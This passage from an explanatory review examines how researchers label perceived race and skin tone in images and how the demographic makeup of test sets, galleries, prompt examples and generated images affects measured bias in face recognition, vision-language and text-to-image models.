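Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that their labels are accurate. Nearly three quarters of the workers were American, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that the workers' similar backgrounds may explain how much they agreed. None of the studies described here compares annotators' labels with what the people in the photographs said about themselves.

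The closest evidence comes from *VALID* (2023), in which viewers named the race of computer-generated figures designed to represent particular groups. Viewers of every background recognised nearly all the Asian, Black and White figures more than 90% of the time. For Middle Eastern and North African figures, viewers from the same group were right 68.0% of the time and other viewers 40.4%. For American Indian and Alaska Native figures, the rates were 75.0% and 57.8%. Real people in photographs may be harder to classify, since designers can make a figure look typical of its group.

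Latino people are difficult to label because their appearance varies widely. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) included a test of how people perceive faces. Sixteen participants called one face Hispanic or Latino, 12 called it White, and one called it Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The first two answers could both be right, since a person can be both White and Latino.

A single label may also cover several of a country's ethnic groups. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people are separate groups in Nigerian politics, but annotators using FairFace's categories would usually label all of them Black. A test set that showed only Yoruba people would then get the same labels as one that matched Nigeria's ethnic makeup. The score for people labelled Black would be almost the same as the overall score, so it could not reveal a gap between Nigerian ethnic groups.

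More careful annotators would not solve this, because the categories don't include the groups in question. A developer could add Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to the list, but viewers would then have to tell them apart. Nigerian annotators might sometimes manage it from cues such as clothing. The studies above tested only broad groups, so they don't show how often such guesses would be right.

### Classifiers and the labels they learn from

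A classifier learns to reproduce the judgments of the people who labelled its training images. The classifier in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) matched the labels on 84% of 1,000 FairFace images. Those labels recorded perceived race, so the figure doesn't show how often the classifier matched how the people pictured would describe their own race.

Labels vary between collections. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a separate classifier on each of four face collections that all used the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. The classifier trained on a collection called BFW matched 90% of BFW's labels but only 64% of FairFace's.

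This may be because the annotators applied different rules, or because FairFace contains kinds of faces that are missing from BFW, which shows only 800 people. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same collection usually agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did, although they had learned from a third as many images. This suggests that the rules differed.

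Khan and Fu then gathered pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, and measured how well the four original classifiers agreed about each group:

| Region | More agreement | Kappa | Less agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |

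Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections partly encode stereotypes. Of the four categories, the classifiers agreed most about Black faces, perhaps because the collections contain a narrow range of them. A developer who used such a classifier to pick out Black people in Ethiopia could miss many Ethiopians.

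Using several pictures of each person might not help. Khan and Fu studied people with many photographs and found that the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about some individuals.

### How researchers labelled 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled people on a much larger scale. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train vision-language models. The labelling had six steps:

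1. A detection program drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million people.
2. The researchers listed keywords for seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. Most keywords were countries in regions that they associated with a group. Nigeria stood for Black, for example, Brazil for Latino and France for White.
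3. They searched the captions for these keywords and drew one million people per group from the matching images.
4. Three vision-language models chose a group, or "unclear", for each person. The researchers kept a person as an example of a group only if all three models chose the group that the keyword suggested.
5. They took 25,000 examples of each group, added 25,000 people whom all three models had called unclear, and trained a classifier on 80% of the total.
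6. The classifier labelled all 200 million people.

The fourth step eliminated most of the candidates. The models' labels all matched the keyword for 33.5% of the Black candidates but only 2.7% of the Latino ones. Some of the rejected pictures were probably irrelevant, since a caption that mentions Brazil may accompany a picture of a foreign tourist.

The classifier correctly classified 87% of the examples held back for testing, but these had passed the same filter, so they were probably easier than ordinary pictures. It recognised 91% of the Latino examples, one of the best results for any group, perhaps because the filter had kept only people whose appearance all three models associated with Latinos.

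Girrbach and colleagues also had two annotators label 648 images. The classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.65). In the full collection, the classifier labelled more than half of the people "unclear".

The filter also removes national minorities from the examples. If a picture of a Black baker is captioned "a French baker", the keyword indicates White but the three models label her Black, so the method discards the picture. It would also discard pictures of a Nigerian of Lebanese descent whom the models labeled Middle Eastern and a Māori New Zealander whom they didn't label White. Brazilians count as examples of Latinos only if the models label them Latino rather than Black or White, although more than half of Brazilians describe themselves as Black (*preta*) or White (*branca*). The method keeps pictures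 of such people only if the caption also contains a keyword for the group the models chose. The country list omits some places, including Kazakhstan and Fiji.

The final classifier doesn't see captions, so it can still label the French baker Black if she resembles the examples from elsewhere. It is more likely to fail if members of a minority look or dress differently from the people in those examples. Typical examples suit Girrbach and colleagues' purpose, which was to study stereotypes across a huge web collection, but they would be a poor basis for checking a French or Brazilian quota.

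### What labelling errors do to a small group

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the results for a small group. In the earlier margin-of-error example, a proportional set of 1,000 images had 20 of group D. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of those 20 and wrongly assigns 3% of the other 980 to the group. It would label 47 images as group D, but only 18 of them would show members of the group.

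The developer would think the set had more than twice as many pictures of group D as it needed. The bias test would also measure an error rate of about 16% for "group D", roughly half the true rate, because the model makes errors on only about 7% of the other groups' pictures.

In an equal set, with 250 pictures of each group, the same classifier would label about 248 pictures as group D, about 23 of them wrongly. The measured error rate would be 28%, close to the true 30%. (Both calculations assume that the mislabelled pictures are no harder for the model than others from the same groups.) Proportional sets therefore need more accurate labels than equal sets, at least for small groups.

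### Birthplace and skin tone as proxies

Birthplace is a poor proxy for ethnicity in a country with several ethnic groups, as the case of France showed. But it can reveal more than country of residence. Of Ego4D's 66 participants in Saudi Arabia, only three were born there, while 12 were born in China.

Skin tone has the advantage of being visible. Many researchers use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Schumann and colleagues explain that it originally had four types, based on skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. Dermatologists later added two darker types to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, but critics say it is still skewed towards light skin. An annotator who sees only a photograph can't know how easily the person burns.

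The Monk scale, named after Ellis Monk of Harvard University, has ten tones and was made for describing appearance. Annotators choose the closest colour sample, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Skin Tone in the Wild* to label 3,564 people, and had extra annotators check 1,000 of them. On average, two annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time, compared with 28% if they had chosen at random.

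Lighting causes many of the difficulties. Matias and colleagues note that under intense light, someone with the darkest tone can look like tone 3. Some researchers calculate skin tone directly from the pixels, often with the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan( (*L* − 50) / *b* ) × 180 / π

Here *L* is lightness and *b* measures how yellow or blue the colour is. Brighter light changes *L*, and the formula ignores the balance of red and green. The classifier that Matias and colleagues trained on whole face images was within one step of the annotators' label about 90% of the time. To account for lighting, FHIBE records two tones. Participants report their natural skin tone, which reviewers can't change, and their apparent tone in the picture, which reviewers can correct.

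The annotators' own background may matter too. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label the skin tone in 38 pictures of 19 people, each shown in good and in difficult lighting. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures. On two of these, the photographers in India chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States chose tones 5 to 7. This is weak evidence, because about two such differences could arise by chance. But a larger study by the same researchers, with crowdworkers in five regions, also found systematic differences between regions. *Skin Deep* (2023), by contrast, found that annotators' own skin tone explained at most 10% of the variation in the tones they chose, and the link was not statistically significant.

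Skin tone can't show whether a test set matches a country's ethnic shares, because the same tone occurs in many ethnic groups and most groups include several tones. It is the right label for some other questions, such as whether a model describes dark-skinned people less accurately in poor light. To find enough people with dark skin, Matias and colleagues drew heavily on CASIA-Face-Africa, the collection in which Hausa people far outnumber everyone else. It supplied more people with tones 7 to 10 than any other source. A test set balanced by skin tone could therefore show dark skin mainly on members of one ethnic group.

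### The dispute over inferring race

Many researchers object to inferring race from faces at all. Race is a social category, and a photograph can't show how someone identifies. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that labelling systems erase people who don't fit the categories, and that later researchers may treat arbitrary labels as facts. Software that sorts faces by race for a fairness test could also help the police or an employer single out a minority. Girrbach and colleagues release their race labels and classifiers only to people who request them and accept terms of use, and say that nobody should use the labels for surveillance or profiling.

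Defenders of such labels reply that people suffer discrimination because of the race others believe them to be, and that researchers can't measure this without recording perceived race. For example, Girrbach and colleagues found that among LAION-400M images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection, and the share labelled Black was about one and a half times as high. This pattern would have been very hard to find without inferred labels, because researchers couldn't have asked 200 million people how they identify.

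This is a convincing case for using inferred labels to study how datasets and models treat people who look a certain way. It doesn't justify using them to claim that a test set matches a census, which counts people by their own answers. Girrbach and colleagues themselves recommend that new image collections let people identify themselves where possible. A developer who recruits volunteers for a national test set can ask them which group they belong to. If the volunteers consent, the developer could also have local annotators label the same pictures to measure how often perceived and self-reported groups differ in that country.

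## Experiments that change who is in the test set

Once the photographs have group labels, a tester can keep the model fixed, vary the mix of people and see how the scores change. The calculations for the invented countries were based on the assumption that a model's error rate for a group stays the same whoever else is in the test set. If that is true, the mix affects only the overall score, and reweighting can correct it. The clearest experiments are in face recognition, where the assumption holds for one kind of task but not another.

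### Matching two faces and searching a gallery

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. In one-to-one matching, it compares two photographs and reports a match if their similarity is above a threshold. A phone does this when someone tries to unlock it with their face. In a gallery search, it compares one photograph with a collection of photographs of known people and returns the most similar ones. Police use such searches to look for a suspect among custody photographs.

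A one-to-one decision depends on only two photographs, but the result of a search can depend on who else is in the gallery, because any of them could be returned as a wrong match.

Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, measured this with photographs of celebrities. Each gallery had 406 people, with about 17 pictures of each. The software took every picture in turn, searched all the others, and scored a success if the closest one showed the same person. Cherepanova and colleagues varied the share of men from none to all, drew five random galleries for each mix and averaged the results. The table shows one of their six models:

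| Men in gallery | Women in gallery | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 365 | 96.4% | 90.5% | 5.9 |
| 122 | 284 | 95.7% | 90.7% | 5.0 |
| 203 | 203 | 95.2% | 91.4% | 3.8 |
| 284 | 122 | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.6 |
| 365 | 41 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 0.6 |

Raising a group's share lowered the accuracy for that group. The software rarely confuses a man with a woman, so each extra woman in the gallery is another possible wrong match for women but makes little difference to men. A tester who used only the last gallery would conclude that the model is almost equally accurate for men and women. This model showed the largest effect. For one of the most accurate models, cutting women's share from 80% to 20% raised their accuracy only from 96.1% to 96.9%.

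Adding more pictures of each person has the opposite effect, because each one is another chance of a correct match. Cherepanova and colleagues also built galleries with 406 men and 406 women and varied only the number of pictures per person. With about 14 pictures of each woman and three of each man, the same model's accuracy was 89.3% for women and 87.0% for men. With the numbers reversed, it was 76.6% for women and 94.0% for men. A developer who gives a group 80% of the images therefore also has to decide how many people those images show.

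### Why reweighting fails for searches

A group's accuracy in a search belongs partly to the gallery, so changing the weights afterwards can't recover the result that another gallery would have produced. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the watchlist imbalance effect and give a formula for it. Suppose the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, so any match is false. The chance of at least one false match is

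1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* × (1 − *q*)^*M*

where *N* is the number of people in the gallery from the same group, *M* is the number from other groups, and *p* and *q* are the chances of a false match with one person of each kind. Usually *p* is larger than *q*, because people in the same group tend to look more alike to the software.

Take the invented country whose groups make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the population, and a gallery of 10,000 people. Let *p* be 1 in 100,000 and *q* 1 in 1,000,000 for every group, so that the software is equally good at one-to-one matching for all four:

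| Group | False match rate, proportional gallery | False match rate, equal gallery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| B | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| C | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| D | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Country | 5.6% | 3.2% |

Reweighting the results from the equal gallery gives 3.2% whatever the weights, but the rate in a proportional gallery would be 5.6%. To predict how often a national search system will produce false matches, the tester needs a gallery that resembles the real one and is about as large, since a bigger gallery contains more look-alikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that, in galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, each doubling in size reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount.

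Drozdowski and colleagues tested their formula on photographs of about 13,000 people. The software was almost four times as likely to confuse two women as two men, and far less likely to confuse a woman with a man. In a balanced gallery, women therefore had more false matches. In a gallery that was 75% male, the rates for men and women were nearly identical, and at 90% male, men had the higher rate. The formula somewhat overestimated the rates but accurately predicted the ratio between them. It assumes that the software compares the photograph with each person separately. NIST, the US standards institute, says that most search software works this way but a significant minority doesn't. For those systems, according to NIST, testers can measure group differences only by running actual searches.

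Differences in the software can matter more than the gallery. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police search more than 19 million custody photographs. Quinn, a journalist at DIGIT, reports that tests of the software gave a false positive rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These figures don't separate the effect of the software from the effect of who is in the gallery. A tester could separate them only by varying the gallery.

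Cherepanova and colleagues also warn about the common practice of splitting one collection at random into training and test sets, which gives both the same imbalance. When 90% of the people in both sets were men, the model in the first table made 1.46 times as many errors on women as on men. On a balanced test set, the ratio was 2.74 for a model trained on the same mix. Training on few women had made the model worse at recognising them, but the imbalanced test set hid much of this effect because women were easier to find in a gallery that contained few of them.

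### Differences between the photographs

For one-to-one matching, the number of people in each group matters much less. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) drew samples of 50, 100 and 200 people from each of eight groups and found no significant difference in the similarity scores. A small sample still gives a less precise result. They argue that balancing head counts is the wrong goal, because photo quality, head angle, brightness and age all affect accuracy.

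Test sets with equal numbers from each group usually don't control for features such as brightness. In three such sets, Wu and Bowyer found that the average brightness of a face ranged from below 10 to above 220. They consider 116 to 199 suitable for a fair comparison.

To build a better-controlled set, Wu and Bowyer started with VGGFace2, a large collection of web photographs. They removed about a million low-quality pictures, 124,632 blurry ones, and 562,036 in which the person wasn't facing the camera closely enough. They also removed pictures that seemed to carry the wrong person's name and those that were too dark or too bright. The resulting set has 177,227 images of 8,321 people. They deliberately left the group sizes uneven, ranging from 3,631 white men to 188 Black women. They excluded older people because some groups had too few. The group labels come from a classifier trained on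 FairFace, so they record perceived race and gender.

Wu and Bowyer then compared their set with BFW, a set drawn from the same source with equal numbers of people in each group. In each set, they chose a threshold that gave white men the same low false match rate and applied it to everyone. The table shows how many times higher the other groups' rates were:

| Group | BFW | Random sample of VGGFace2 | Wu and Bowyer's set |
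|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Black men | 16.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Black women | 35.7 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| Indian men | 32.3 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Indian women | 33.4 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Asian men | 22.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Asian women | 53.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 |

The rate for Asian women fell from 53 times that of white men to 16 times. But the middle column is a random sample with as many people and images as Wu and Bowyer's set, and it already shows most of the improvement over BFW for most groups, so controlling the photographs explains only part of the difference between the first and last columns. Controlling them made a substantial difference for Asian people and very little for Black women.

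Large gaps also remained in a harder test with 90 people from each group and five pictures of each person. On average, five face recognition models correctly matched pictures of the same person about 15 percentage points more often for white men than for Asian women. Wu and Bowyer had balanced picture quality, so they attribute the remaining gaps to the models. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they picked pictures below each group's own median quality, so the average could still differ between groups, and they hadn't balanced hairstyles or beards. When they selected pairs with a similar area of visible face, the gap between men and women in recognising the same person shrank for three of the four racial groups. After they also removed men with facial hair, the gap grew for Black and Indian people.

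Quality scores are an imperfect guide. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that pictures with poor scores don't always cause matching failures. Singal (2026) also reports, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that newer software still has gaps between groups.

The photographs in a national test set can also differ in quality between groups, even if the set's ethnic shares match the census. A developer could give everyone the same photographic instructions, or compare groups while controlling for brightness or sharpness. Counterfactual image sets go further and change only the person's apparent group. But keeping only bright, frontal pictures would make the test easier than real use of the photo-describing app. If the app's users photograph one group more often in poor light, the tester needs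 to measure the resulting errors as well as their cause.

### Look-alikes and random pairs

Testers also have to choose which people to compare. Most random pairs are easy to tell apart, so some testers use look-alikes. *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance*, an early study, found that accuracy differed substantially with the race of the non-matching faces and also changed when those faces were chosen to resemble the target.

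Two current test sets take opposite approaches. RFW pairs people with the most similar-looking strangers of the same ethnicity, while BFW pairs people at random. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested the same models on both. They summarised the inequality in false match rates with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if all the false matches fall on one group:

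| Model | Inequality on RFW | Inequality on BFW |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, smaller network | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| ArcFace, larger network | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MixFairFace, larger network | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| DeSCon-All, larger network | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| ArcFace, smaller network, unbalanced training data | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Of two training methods meant to reduce unequal errors, MixFairFace looks fairer on RFW and DeSCon-All looks fairer on BFW. Look-alikes don't always make a model seem more unequal, as the last row shows. The two sets also contain different photographs, and on BFW Linghu and colleagues compared people of the same gender as well as the same ethnicity, so the pairing can't explain every difference.

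Some of the differences may be due to chance. The RFW scores change in steps of about 0.06, as they would if only about 11 false matches were divided among the four groups. Moving one false match to another group could then change the score by 0.06 or more. Testing on look-alikes produces more errors from the same number of comparisons, which helps when errors are rare, but the resulting error rate doesn't predict how often the software would confuse two random people.

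### Vision-language models without a gallery

When the photo-describing model is asked about the job of a woman from group D, it doesn't search a gallery, so the other 999 images in the test set don't affect its answer. Group D's error rate therefore doesn't depend on how many images show group A, and the tester can reweight the results. The warnings about photographic quality still apply. The warning about look-alikes does too, because a model choosing between "nurse" and "dental assistant" will make more mistakes than one choosing between "nurse" and "pilot".

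Ranking and retrieval do use a gallery. Suppose a tester asks a model to rank 1,000 photographs by how well they fit "a photo of a surgeon" and looks at the top 20. Even if all four groups have the same proportion of surgeons and the model scores them equally well, group D would supply an average of 0.4 of the top 20 in the proportional set and 5 in the equal set. So the tester has to compare each group's share of the results with its share of the surgeons in the collection. Adding similar people would probably make it harder to find one particular photograph from its caption, as it does with faces, but the face experiments don't show how much harder.

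### Changing the people in the prompt

Two recent experiments with vision-language models kept the test photographs fixed and changed the people in the prompt. Users often put a few solved examples before a question, each with a picture and the right answer, to show the model what they want. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *BiasICL*, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models from 2024 whether skin lesions were malignant. The 104 test images were split equally between people with light and dark skin, and about a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. When the examples they showed the models included a higher share of malignant lesions for one skin tone, most of the models called more of that group's test lesions malignant. The gap between the groups' average predictions reached about 30 percentage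 points. In a similar test comparing men's and women's chest X-rays, the gap reached about 10 points. The difference may be because the models could recognise skin tone from a picture much more reliably than sex from an X-ray.

Balancing the examples did not guarantee equal treatment. Without examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o showed little difference between skin tones. When given examples with the same malignancy rate for both skin tones, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin than for light skin. Adding examples also made it more accurate for people with dark skin and less accurate for people with light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both.

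The study is small. A conference reviewer pointed out that each group had only about 12 malignant test images and that Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times. Xu and colleagues replied that their main results concern how often a model predicts malignancy, which depends less on the particular images than accuracy does, and that most of the results were statistically significant. The reviewer's objection applies most to the findings on GPT-4o's accuracy.

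Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six openly available models examples showing only men, only women, or both equally, and compared the results. In one task, the model had to predict "his" or "her" for a person shown at work. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The effect on captions was much smaller, and three models that answered questions about pictures showed practically none.

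Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that the gender of the people in the examples matters only when the answer contains gendered words. Yet the answers in the skin-lesion test didn't mention skin tone. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues linked a group to a particular answer, while the examples in the question-answering test had no such link. If a developer's examples showed people from group D only as cleaners, the model might call more of them cleaners, even though the answer never mentions ethnicity.

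Some systems pick the examples by searching a pool for pictures similar to the one in the question, so the mix of people in that pool matters too. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia tested this kind of search for captioning, using a pool that was two-thirds male. The search picked too many men, and one model became at least as biased as it had been with male-only examples. Balancing the pool removed only part of the bias, because the search could still pick mostly men for a particular question.

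A tester can also create a gallery by accident. Xu and colleagues put several test questions into each prompt to save money, so the model's input for each answer included other people's pictures. They didn't test whether the mix of people in a batch changed the answers. A tester who wants each group's result to be independent of the rest of the test set should send each photograph in a separate request, with the same examples, if any, that the finished app will use.

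## Generated images as a way to fix the composition

A developer who can't find enough people from a small ethnic group could use a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. This avoids payments, consent forms and withdrawals, and in principle can fill any quota. A generator can also put different people in the same scene, which would be very hard to arrange with volunteers. But the developer has to know which people the generator tends to show, and whether they look like real members of the group.

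### Asking for "a person"

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked four text-to-image models from Western developers and four from Chinese developers for a photorealistic portrait of a person, without saying what kind of person. They collected 1,000 faces from each model, labelled them with the FairFace classifier and compared the mix with the world's population.

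None of the eight models matched the world's racial mix. In three, more than 80% of the faces were White, although only about 11% of the world's people are White by this count. In four, fewer than 1% of the faces were Black, compared with about 17% of the world's people. Excluding the most skewed model, the total variation distance from the world's racial mix ranged from 0.23 to 0.74, so a developer would have to replace between about a quarter and three quarters of the pictures to match it. In six models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old.

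The 11% is a rough figure, because there are no official statistics on race for the whole world. Wei and colleagues used census figures for some multiracial countries, such as the United States, but mostly assigned entire regions to one race: Europe to White, sub-Saharan Africa to Black, East and Southeast Asia to Asian, and India, Latin America and the remaining regions to "others". A white Argentine therefore counts as "other" in the reference, but the classifier would probably label a picture of her White. This mismatch can't explain the result, though, because White people would make up less than 20% of the world's population even if every Latin American were White.

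The classifier is a more serious limitation of the audit. It labelled race correctly for 90% of the real photographs that Wei and colleagues used to check it, but it did much worse on Indian and Latino faces, so they merged those groups with Middle Eastern faces. Nineteen human raters also often confused the three groups. With the groups merged, the audit can't show whether a generator makes enough Indian faces, which a developer building a test set for Singapore would need to know.

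Images from Western models such as FLUX and SANA matched the populations of Europe and the United States more closely than the world's. Most of the Chinese models made far fewer Asian faces than China's population would require. Writing the prompt in Chinese didn't help, and three of the four made more White faces than they had with English prompts.

Prompt words unrelated to ethnicity can also change the ethnic mix of generated images. When Wei and colleagues asked for a "disgusted" person, the average share of White faces rose from 49% to 81%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26% to 2%. A developer who varied expressions to make a test set more realistic could skew its ethnic composition without noticing.

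Combinations of traits can also be underrepresented. In the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 97% of people were under 40, 17% were women and 14% were Black. If these traits were independent, 2.3% of the pictures would have shown young Black women, but only 0.6% did.

### Surnames, jobs and places in the United States

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison with a single country in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked three models for pictures of a person with a certain surname or job, or from a certain place, such as "a person from Baltimore", and compared the results with US census data for that surname, job or place. They used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 pictures per prompt, for a total of 15,000 pictures from each model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, labelled every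 person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

The table shows the average total variation distance from the census:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Jobs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Surnames | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Chance accounts for a small part of these distances. For a prompt with the same mix of groups as the whole country, a perfect generator would still have an average distance of about 0.07, because 100 random pictures rarely match any set of shares exactly.

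The share of Black people in pictures from Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, was below the census share on every prompt where the census share was above 5%. Only 172 of its 15,000 pictures were labeled Black, even though Mucher and colleagues had deliberately included the surnames, jobs and places most common among each racial group. All three models did well with surnames that point clearly to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, but worse with Charles, a surname with a large share of Black bearers.

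Again, the results depend on automatic labels. Two members of the team labelled 300 of the pictures and agreed with each other slightly more than with Gemini (kappa of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.72). Agreement about Hispanic people was much weaker, at 0.46, and Gemini often chose Hispanic for people the team members considered White. The shortfall in Black faces is too large for such errors to explain, but the figures for Hispanic people are unreliable, and they affect the overall distances. Generated people also can't report their own ethnicity, so any comparison of this kind is between perceived ethnicity and the self-reported ethnicity in the census.

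Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of the models, so the companies' best generators may do better or worse.

### Writing the quotas into the prompts

A developer who wants 150 pictures of group B can write 150 prompts that name the group. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that automates this:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, a country's shares or the world's.
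2. A language model looks up the shares for the subject of the picture and gives its sources and its confidence. In one example, the shares for "doctor" were 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.
3. The system writes a prompt for each group and divides the pictures in proportion. For 100 doctors, this means 55, 20, 6 and 19 pictures.
4. If there are no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user sets another target.

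Nizam and Davis tested equal shares on 30 occupations. In high-status jobs, one generator's pictures showed people with the two darkest skin types less than 2% of the time with ordinary prompts and 30% of the time with the new ones. To measure the remaining error, they sorted the pictures into light, medium and dark skin and calculated

Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is each category's share of the pictures and *q* is the target, here one third. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Shares of about 63%, 19% and 19% would give the first figure, and shares of about 47%, 26% and 26% the second. The error also fell for the other three generators they tried.

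Nizam and Davis wrote the prompts using racial groups but measured skin tone, because they think race can't be judged reliably from a picture. Nobody checked whether the people in the "Asian" pictures looked Asian, so these results don't show that the system can meet an ethnic quota.

Generators also respond more strongly to some words than to others. Nizam and Davis tried an older method that adds words about a person's identity to the prompt, and found that 77% to 93% of the resulting pictures showed dark skin when the target was a third. They suggest that captions in the training data rarely mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, but asking for dark skin has a strong effect. A developer should therefore count people in the finished pictures, not in the prompts, and take the target shares directly from a census rather than from a language model.

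A Brazilian quota would be harder to check. The developer could write 453 prompts for *parda* people, but the generator might produce a narrower range of faces than exists among Brazilians who choose that category. None of these studies tested generators on census categories from outside the United States.

### Equal, national or global shares

Researchers disagree about what share of each group a generator should aim for. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) applies the multi-group measure described earlier to generators and lets the reference depend on the prompt. A user may want as many women as men in images of chief executives, but equal shares would be absurd in images of German soldiers in 1943. Google was widely criticized when its Gemini model generated racially diverse images of such soldiers.

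For present-day jobs, there are good arguments for and against matching the actual workforce. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5% of American lawyers are Black. A generator that matched this figure would be accurate, but a child who asked for pictures of lawyers would rarely see a Black one. Mucher and colleagues don't recommend either target and say that one school district might want its pictures to match the local population while another might prefer more equal shares. They argue that US public bodies could face constitutional challenges if they required AI companies to meet racial targets, so their audit only reports how far the images differ from census figures.

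Matching each group's share of the world population might suit a product with users everywhere, but most people in pictures for a Polish newspaper would then be non-Polish. Nizam and Davis leave the decision to the user and record it so that others can object. They acknowledge that someone could use the same system to exclude a group.

Choosing the ethnic makeup of the images is easier for a developer building a bias test, because the test set only has to measure a model, and these arguments are about what viewers ought to see. As with photographs, equal numbers work best for comparing groups. A set of generated people that matches the country's ethnic makeup would be worth making only if it gave a reliable national error rate, and generated scenes are a poor basis for estimating that rate.

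### Changing only the person

A counterfactual image set shows the same scene several times with only one feature changed, such as the person's apparent ethnicity. This rules out other explanations for a gap between groups.

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduces PAIRS, a collection of 200 generated pictures of 50 scenes. Fraser and Kiritchenko used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to create a scene such as a person cooking dinner. Then they asked for variations until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same picture. They checked by eye that any other differences were trivial. Many of the scenes are deliberately ambiguous, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse.

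Fraser and Kiritchenko gave the pictures to four vision-language models. All four chose the male-dominated job more often for men than for women, whereas an unbiased model could refuse to guess the person's job, guess at random, or give the same answer for all four people. Two of the models also gave white people significantly higher social status than Black people. When a multiple-choice question asked whether someone was doing something criminal or innocent, the answers showed no significant racial difference. But when the researchers asked for stories and descriptions of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime and none associated the white woman with it.

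Making such pictures by hand takes a lot of work. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, automated the process:

1. They combined 260 occupations with different races, genders and physical characteristics to write 54,080 captions, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor".
2. They generated 100 candidate pictures for each caption with Stable Diffusion. To keep the scene the same, they made the pictures in a set share part of the internal calculation that links words to areas of the picture.
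3. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well pictures and text match, to discard pictures that didn't fit their captions or weren't similar enough to the rest of their set. Another program removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable content.
4. They used CLIP again to discard sets in which it could not detect the intended race, gender or physical characteristic in enough of the pictures.

About 3% of the 5.4 million candidates were left, or 170,832 pictures in 13,824 sets. In a sample of 100 sets that varied race and gender, the last filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

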